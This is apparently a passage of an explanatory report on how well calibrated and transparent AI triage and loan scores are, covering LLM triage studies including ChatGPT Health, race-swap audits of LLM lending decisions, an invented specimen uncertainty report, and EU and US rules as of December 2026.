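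Sol was the best at choosing actions, and Jev had the best Brier score though it came fourth at choosing actions. This can happen because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose that, for each of two patients, a cautious model gives a 45% probability to a wrong action, 40% to the right one and 15% to a third. It chooses wrongly both times, with a Brier score of 0.585. A model that is certain both times and right once chooses better, but its average score is 1.0, which is worse.

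Jev's lead is small, and with only 62 cases a different sample could easily reverse it. But Jev did slightly worse than the fixed guess on the log score (1.371 against 1.347), which penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily.

The fixed guess had by far the lowest calibration error. It always gave its highest probability, 36.5%, to non-urgent care, which was the right action 35.6% of the time, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. But like the program that gave every emergency patient a 2.7% risk, it did not distinguish between patients.

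### The questions that the models did not ask

In 37 of the 135 decisions, the right action was to ask for more information. The models chose it between 0 and 10 times. They were much better at recognising urgent cases, identifying 22 to 26 of the 26.

The models failed to deal with partial observability. They mostly acted on alarming facts in the record, but when an important fact was missing, they usually recommended care as if the record were complete, whereas a nurse could ask the patient another question.

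You and colleagues then asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient to choose a type of care. It now identified 36 of the 37 cases that needed more information, but it also flagged 54 of the other 98. Whether this is better depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose that advising a patient without a necessary fact is m times as bad as asking a needless question. With the original four choices, Jev advised without a necessary fact 34 times and asked one needless question, for a total harm of 34m + 1. With the separate question, the total is m + 54, which is lower if m is above about 1.6. Failing to ask a diabetic patient about blood sugar is probably much more than 1.6 times as bad as asking a needless question. But patients who get needless questions more than half the time may stop answering them.

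The cut-off was part of the problem, since You and colleagues had counted any probability above 50% as a need for more information. They also chose a cut-off on other cases, aiming for false alarms in no more than 10% of those that needed no question. On the 135 test decisions, this cut-off found 26 of the 37 cases that needed a question and raised 15 false alarms among the other 98. With 11 cases missed, the total harm is 11m + 15, the lowest of the three if m is between about 0.6 and 3.9. The false alarm rate was 15%, above the intended limit of 10%, so a clinic would have to check the cut-off on its own patients. In a follow-up, rewording the question changed 15 of the 135 answers, while repeating it word for word changed only one.

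You and colleagues asked only Jev the separate question, so it is unclear whether this would help the other models as much. They also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, the intermediate text that a model can produce before answering, and some models might have asked more questions with it on. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already an old model when the tests ran in September 2026.

Models seem to handle missing facts better when they are allowed to give conditional advice, such as "go to hospital if you also have a fever". A study by You and colleagues tested this with 453 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench dataset. In 180 of them, the need for emergency care depended on something the patient had not mentioned, and the five models recognised between 62% and 86% of these. Jev recognised the most, but it also gave conditional advice in 61 of the 134 conversations where nothing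 suggested an emergency.

Qiu and colleagues had more success with a separate check. They hid the model's diagnosis and reasoning, asked the same model to rate how sufficient the evidence was on a five-step scale, and read the token probabilities of the five steps. In the half of the cases with the highest scores, 3 of 276 diagnoses were wrong. Five repeated consultations gave the same result but took about five times as much computing. On a collection of cases from many medical specialties, however, the model was right only 48% of the time. The procedure sent all of those cases to a doctor, which was appropriate for such a weak model but saved no work.

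### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. They then made 16 versions of each vignette by varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses in all.

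Each prompt instructed the software to choose one of four levels of urgency, give its confidence, and not ask questions. Three doctors had used clinical guidelines to decide the right level in advance. In half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the results for the other half, where they accepted only one.

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
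|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The software gave the right answer for 35% of people who could stay at home and told the other 65% to see a doctor. Pulse, a British publication for doctors, reported the 35% correctly, but some news accounts treated it as an error rate. When the vignette included no measurements, the software got only 4.7% of the stay-at-home cases right.

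The headline result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, comes from only two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that was not responding fully to an inhaler, where 28 of 32 responses were not urgent enough. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood, where 5 of 32 were not urgent enough. In all 33 errors, the software advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

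Later in January, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. The software was right in all 128 tests. Adding these to the original emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Because a different choice of scenarios would change the rate again, neither figure estimates how often the software misses real emergencies. The more useful finding is that ChatGPT Health recognised obvious emergencies but often failed when the danger lay in how the illness might develop. In the asthma cases, its explanations often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, as though that were reassuring.

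The model's stated confidence did not help identify its errors, averaging 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even this small difference seems to have come from some vignettes being easier than others, because among responses to the same vignette, more confident answers were not more often correct.

### When the answer format decides the score

One of the journal's reviewers objected that patients do not write prompts like these, and that a model might hedge more if allowed to answer freely. The reviewer later pointed out that the 16 versions of each vignette mostly produced the same answers, so the 960 responses provide less evidence than their number suggests.

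In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the first objection. They ran one version of each of the 60 vignettes through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the format but not the medical facts. The table shows the under-triage rate for the four emergency vignettes.

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
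|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models acted as judges, assigning each free-text answer to a level of urgency. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no measurements, the models giving advice typically said to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges often scored this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". All the under-triaged answers to the rewritten messages were of this kind, and none recommended a longer wait.

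This makes the 50% less alarming, but it doesn't show that the advice was safe, because a patient with ketoacidosis has to understand the conditions, own a meter and act on the reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question whether the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues had based that answer on asthma guidelines, but a doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought other answers were acceptable. If the doctor is right, much of the 52% disappears, because 28 of the 33 errors were asthma cases. But this was one doctor reviewing a small sample.

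The comparison with ChatGPT Health is also narrower than it looks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the same four vignettes in the versions they used, so the fair comparison for their 17% is 25%, not 52%.

In free text, 60% of the models' answers made the advice conditional on missing facts, and 37% asked the patient at least one question, according to a keyword search by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Models can therefore respond to missing information when the format lets them, which suggests that the four choices in CARE-Bench explain some of the failures there. The choices do not explain all of them, because in the original CARE-Bench paper, cited by You and colleagues, models answering in their own words asked for necessary information only 33.5% of the time.

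Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that models do best on tidy vignettes and would give real patients worse advice. Rewriting the vignettes as patient messages gave mixed results. Across all 60 vignettes, the models were right 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, 84.4% with a patient's wording and a one-letter answer, and 78.7% with a patient's wording and a free-text answer. But the rewritten messages still contained every relevant fact, which real messages often do not.

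### OpenAI's reply and newer models

OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model, according to Pulse. OpenAI had also said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The objection about typical use has some merit, given how much the answer format matters. But Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on how people use the product, and OpenAI is in a better position to provide it. The disclaimer is a weaker defense, because someone with chest pain who asks a health chatbot whether to go to hospital is asking for triage, regardless of the terms of use.

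The version tested is probably out of date. The researchers logged the underlying model as a form of GPT-5 mini. In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default for free users, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July it announced a space in ChatGPT for medical records (CBS News, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

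*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports independent results for some newer models on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 eleven (22%). These rates are well below 52%, but the questions were different, and the scoring accepted some answers that did not match the reference exactly. The samples are also small, and four errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The newer models may well be better at triage, but finding out by how much would require repeating the January test on the current product.

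### What happens when people type the questions

In all these tests, a researcher gave the model the facts. Bean and colleagues instead tested how well members of the public did with a language model's help, in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave each of 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios to act out. Some had to use one of three language models to decide what was wrong and what to do about it, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

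When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right course of action about 56% of the time. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and choosing the right action less than 45% of the time.

Ranji attributes the drop partly to users, who left out information or misunderstood the answers, and partly to the models, which sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar descriptions inconsistently. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which have all since been replaced. OpenAI said that the version of ChatGPT in the study had been replaced and that it had since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A newer model that asks better questions might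 get more of the facts, but the outcome would still depend on people answering accurately and following the advice.

Missing details can also spoil the calibration of a model that was well calibrated on complete records. Suppose 1,000 people have mild chest discomfort. A hundred of them also have pain in one arm, and 20 of those (20%) are having a heart attack, compared with 9 of the other 900 (1%). Such a model gives the two groups risks of 20% and 1%. If half of the people with arm pain do not mention it, the model gives a risk of 1% to 950 people, of whom 19 (2%) are having a heart attack. The stated risk is half the true one, so patients at the 2% threshold for urgent care appear able to wait. An evaluation that uses complete vignettes cannot detect this error.

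### Changing one detail in a triage question or a loan application

The 16 versions of each ChatGPT Health vignette show whether the software responds to details that should make little difference. Comments from friends or family that played down the symptoms had the clearest effect. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, 13.3% of responses differed from the usual one when these comments were included, compared with 3.3% when they were not. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, so there is clearer evidence that the comments made the advice less stable than that they made it less cautious.

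The study found no significant effect of race. Among the more serious cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. With so few errors, the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been between half and seven and a half times those for white patients, so the result is weak evidence of equal treatment.

Researchers can use the same method to audit lending decisions by changing only the applicant's race. Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang did this in 2024 with real mortgage applications, assigning them different races and credit scores. They asked language models from three leading companies whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for people with low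 credit scores and for riskier loans. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval.

Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. The result therefore depends on a sentence in the prompt, and a lender who rewrites the prompt would have to repeat the audit. Newer models have replaced those in the experiment, so the 120-point figure should not be applied to current ones. The method is still useful, because a lender can run thousands of paired applications through a new model before using it on real applicants.

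A model could pass such an audit with inaccurate risk estimates, for example by giving every applicant the same risk. The public mortgage data used in the experiment include the lender's decision but not whether the borrower repaid, so researchers cannot use them to test whether estimates of default risk are calibrated.

Bowen and his co-authors also found that the models' recommendations closely matched the decisions of real lenders. A model can match lenders by copying their habits, including their mistakes, so this agreement is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. Epic's original sepsis model had a similar problem, because it learned partly from what clinicians had already recognised.

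### Testing a language model's default probabilities

To test calibration, a lender could ask the language model for default probabilities on old loans with known outcomes. If the model gave round numbers, as Qiu and colleagues' model did, many borrowers would share a score, and that score could equal the lender's approval threshold. If 200 of 1,000 applicants got exactly 5% and the threshold was 5%, the approval rate would differ by 20 percentage points depending on whether the lender approved those 200.

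Testing a model on old loans may also make it look better than it is. If its training text runs to 2025, it includes reports of the inflation and rising defaults that followed loans made in 2021. When the lender asks about a 2021 application, the model may use knowledge no underwriter had at the time. A conventional score trained only on earlier loans doesn't have this advantage, so comparing the two would be unfair.

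The lender could avoid this by using only loans made after the model's training text ends, but it would then have to wait two years for the outcomes, and language models are replaced sooner than that. The studies described here tested ChatGPT's underlying models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 within a single year. By the time a lender knew whether one model's probabilities were right, it would probably be using another, and a recalibration fitted to the old model might not suit the new one.

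A lender can avoid much of this by using the language model to read documents and a conventional credit score to predict repayment. The model might record from an applicant's bank statements that her income varied by 40% from month to month, and the score would use that figure alongside her debts and payment history. The lender can check the figure against the statements without waiting to see whether she repays. It would still have to compare the scores with actual repayments, and recheck a sample of documents whenever it changed the language model.

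## What a sound uncertainty report contains and what the law asks for

A nurse who sees a risk score of 1.6% needs to know what the number refers to and how far to trust it. Most of that information describes the tool and stays the same for months, so a hospital or lender can put it on one sheet for the staff who choose and check the software. The rest is specific to the patient or applicant and belongs on the screen beside the score.

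### What to put in the report

The sheet should first state the predicted outcome and the period it covers, because the same sepsis alert can mean a much higher risk over a whole hospital stay than over the next eight hours. It should also state the care or loan terms that the prediction assumes. It should then give the population and years the data came from, since a score can lose its calibration in another hospital or a worse economy.

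The report should show calibration as counts of local cases near the threshold in use, because expected calibration error (ECE) can hide errors there. It should repeat the counts for every group large enough to check, since a score can be right overall but wrong for self-employed applicants. It should also show how many cases have no known outcome, because a score that is right for tested patients can be far too high for untested ones.

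The screen should list the inputs that were missing for this person, because those values could move the score across the threshold. It should also show when the tool abstains, since abstentions can fall mostly on people with little data on file. Finally, it should give the date of the latest check and the dates of the cases in it. For example, a lender that checked two-year defaults in January 2026 was looking at loans made in 2023 or earlier.

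Both specimens below are invented.

| | Triage score (invented) | Loan score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold | 1.6%; urgent care above 2% | 4.6%; refusal above 5% |
| Outcome and period | Heart attack within 30 days if the patient waits | 90 days behind on the mortgage within 24 months, on the terms requested |
| Data behind the score | 210,000 adults with chest pain, four hospitals, 2021–2024 | 180,000 mortgages, five lenders, 2018–2022 |
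| Local calibration near the threshold | Scores of 1.5–2.5%: 66 heart attacks in 3,000 patients (2.2%) | Scores of 4–6%: 232 defaults in 4,000 loans (5.8%) |
| Same check, this person's group | Aged 80 or over: 14 in 400 (3.5%) | Fewer than three credit accounts: 45 in 500 (9%) |
| Outcomes never seen | 1,900 of the 3,000 had no troponin test; records omit heart attacks treated elsewhere | The lender refused one in five applicants with these scores |
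| Missing for this person | List of current medicines | Record of rent payments |
| When the tool abstains | No pulse or main complaint on record: 3% of patients | No credit account: 2% of applicants |
| Last checked | September 2026, on arrivals from July 2025 to June 2026 | January 2026, on loans made in 2023 |

In both specimens, the rest of the report supports a different decision than the score does. The patient's score of 1.6% would send her to the waiting room, but patients of her age with scores near 2% had heart attacks 3.5% of the time. That rate is based on only fourteen heart attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, and counting heart attacks treated elsewhere would raise it. She should probably get urgent care.

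The applicant's estimated risk of 4.6% is low enough for her to get the loan. If her risk is really 9%, as it was for borrowers with equally thin files, the lender's expected loss would be $2,400 at the costs used earlier. A rent record could lower the risk estimate, so it makes sense to ask her for one.

A triage nurse doesn't have time to read nine rows. If the hospital knows that its score is too low for patients over 80, it should correct the score and show the nurse the corrected figure with a note about the missing medicines.

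### How this compares with TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a guideline for reporting studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It covers both regression and machine learning, and its checklist has 27 main items, including the outcome and its time horizon, the sources and dates of the data, the treatments patients received, and the handling of missing data. The checklist gives calibration as an example of a performance measure that researchers should specify, but it doesn't set a required level or call for results near the threshold.

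Under some later items in a completed *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe how to handle poor or unavailable inputs when the model is in use. Confidence intervals are worth reporting, and a fuller version of the specimens would include them.

The guideline has no item on abstention and none specifically on outcomes that went unrecorded because of an earlier decision, although the items on missing data and treatment come close. The biggest difference is that TRIPOD+AI covers a study, which ends, while a hospital may use a score for years. A nurse could read a paper that satisfies every item and still not know how the model performed in her department last year. The checklist also assesses reporting, not quality. The researchers who filled in that form marked one item "Partially reported" and model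 updating "Not applicable", which is a proper use of it.

### The rules in December 2026

Five sets of rules apply most directly to triage and loan scores in the European Union and the United States. None requires a score to be calibrated or an individual's score to have a stated uncertainty. The table shows how close each comes to requiring either.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Nearest to calibration | Nearest to a stated uncertainty |
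|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Not yet applicable to these systems | Declared level of accuracy | Known circumstances that affect accuracy |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Current, not binding | Results of validation studies | Notice of missing or unexpected inputs |
| US certification of health records | Binding until 28 December | Measures of "validity" | Known limitations of the tool |
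| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Binding | Periodic revalidation of some scoring systems | None |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Current, not binding | Comparison of outputs with outcomes | Communication of a model's limitations |

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of these, including systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores for purposes other than detecting fraud.

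Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the developer must give the hospital or lender instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

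These articles do not mention calibration, and they leave the choice of accuracy metric open, so a developer could declare an AUC, which does not measure calibration. One could argue that Articles 13 and 14 imply calibration, because a lender cannot correctly interpret a 5% default risk unless about 5% of borrowers given that estimate default. That reading seems fair, but whether it holds depends on how regulators and standards bodies interpret the text.

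None of this binds lenders or hospitals yet. An amendment called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which include credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as an article in the National Law Review explains. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

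A triage tool that is a medical device and needs approval from an outside body follows the product route. Annex III also names emergency triage, so the same tool could arguably fall under both dates, which are eight months apart. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

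In the meantime, the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to such a tool and requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to indicate the limits of each device's accuracy. This is closer to a stated uncertainty than anything in Articles 13 to 15, but those limits describe the device's general performance and don't give a nurse a range for an individual patient.

### When the FDA treats software as a medical device

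In American law, the first question is instead whether the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category in 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion. The agency issued this version on 6 January and corrected it on 29 January, and the guidance is not binding.

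Software is exempt from regulation as a device only if it is for health professionals and does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing. It must also support the clinician's judgement without directing it, and let the clinician review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA considers that clinicians don't have time for this review when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. The devices listed in the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) therefore include a sepsis alarm, a stroke triage algorithm, and software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to spot possible heart attacks. Most emergency triage scores are probably devices too.

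The time period a prediction covers can determine whether the FDA regulates the software that makes it. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from smoking, weight, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts events in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease was a reason to treat software as a device, which may have discouraged some developers from showing a probability.

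For software that isn't classed as a medical device, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians which inputs the tool needs, what data it learned from and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends showing what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted values. These recommendations cover much of the specimen sheet, but not calibration. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader.

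These recommendations apply only to software whose developers want to keep it outside the device category, so they do not cover most triage alerts. The guidance does not specify what evidence developers of device software must produce. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), although the 29 January version of the current guidance still refers to it.

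Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the legal definition of a device, but the FDA uses other policies to decide when to enforce the device rules. Because the definition depends on intended use, OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health could affect the product's legal status as well as users' expectations.

### Decision support inside health records

Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

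Under the HTI-1 rule, developers of certified systems must document each predictive tool they supply. The governance handbook *ONC HTI-1* counts 31 facts for each tool, including what the output means, which patients the tool is for, how the developer selected the training data, how the tool performed on outside data, and how often the developer checks and updates it. Developers must also report measures of fairness.

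Of the five sets of rules, HTI-1 comes closest to the specimen sheet. But it requires "validity" without prescribing a measure, so reporting an AUC is enough, and developers may mark results from external or local data as unavailable. It also does not address unobserved outcomes.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, will end this requirement by removing the duties to document predictive tools and manage their risks (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027 (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). After that, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract, unless FDA rules or anti-discrimination law give it another way to get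 it.

### What a refused applicant learns

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses an application to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stressed in a 2023 circular. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, according to the CFPB's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*.

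If a lender refused the applicant in the specimen, her notice might give "limited credit experience" as a reason, since it is one of the sample reasons in Regulation B, which implements the Act. That would tell her that the lender knew little about her, which is better than suggesting that she had borrowed badly. But the notice would not include her estimated risk or the 5% threshold, and she might never learn that a rent record could have changed the decision. Regulation B has a separate notice for incomplete applications that lists the missing information, but a thin credit file does not make an application incomplete.

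If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to see the score and the range of possible scores. A score of 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 is not a probability.

Regulation B sets a statistical standard for some scoring systems. A lender may use age as a predictive factor only if it developed the system with accepted statistical methods and periodically revalidates and adjusts it to maintain its "predictive ability". Even then, the lender may not count old age against an applicant. A system that ranks borrowers well but estimates every risk at half its true value could arguably pass, because ranking is a predictive ability too.

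National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued a circular on 5 May 2026 restating the duty to give specific reasons when machine-learning models are used. That would add no new requirement, because the duty already applied to any scoring method.

### Banks and their models

On 17 April 2026, the three main American bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice for testing and monitoring models, including outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. For a score that predicts loan default, this is nearly a calibration check. Under the guidance, persistent errors may justify recalibration.

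But the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover lenders that are not banks, or generative AI models, including the language models that some lenders use to read documents. It defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, so a refused applicant who would have repaid counts, at most, as lost income for the bank.

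The change removed some useful material, including the 2011 guidance's suggestion to report a range of outputs instead of a single estimate to signal uncertainty and avoid false precision. The new text refers more generally to understanding and communicating a model's limitations. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). They plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

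### Should the law require more?

One argument against more rules is that the documentation they require may go unread. ONC removed the documentation duties partly because developers reported that most clinicians did not engage with the documentation. When it proposed the change, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs, as reported in Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), though the documentation duties account for only part of that.

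Critics also argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back useful software, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The developers' report about clinicians is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers save money if the duty goes and a nurse in the middle of a shift was never the most likely reader. The certification firm Drummond Group, in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, describes the documentation as a way for healthcare organisations to see how a tool's developers trained and validated it. The people who need that information are those deciding whether to buy the tool or switch it on. Some commenters on HTI-5 warned that dropping requirements would weaken efforts to keep AI products safe, according to UA.News'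 *14 EHR certification criteria canceled*, which summarises a STAT News report.

Epic's original sepsis model offers evidence both for and against requiring disclosure. The University of Michigan discovered how poorly the model ranked patients only by testing it locally, so requiring Epic to publish its own figures would not have exposed the problem. Requiring a clear statement of how Epic had defined sepsis might have exposed it.

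A legal pass mark for calibration would work badly. A program that gives every patient the average risk would pass, and many hospitals could not tell whether a better program did. A hospital that sees ten patients a week with scores near 2% would need almost six years to collect the roughly 3,000 such patients a proper check requires, and the program would probably have changed by then.

A duty to publish the counts avoids this problem. The same hospital could report eight heart attacks among last year's 520 patients with scores near the threshold. These counts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 3%, so readers could see that the local data are too sparse to show whether such patients can safely wait. Developers already know the outcome, the period and the dates of their data, so reporting these would cost them almost nothing. The main expense would be following up patients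 who went home untested.

The argument for a legal duty is stronger in lending, because a lender's own records never show which refusals were mistakes. A lender already knows what share of applicants it refused just above its threshold and what default rate it assumes for them, so it could publish both figures. No rule in the table requires it to publish either one, or to check the assumed rate by making some of those loans.
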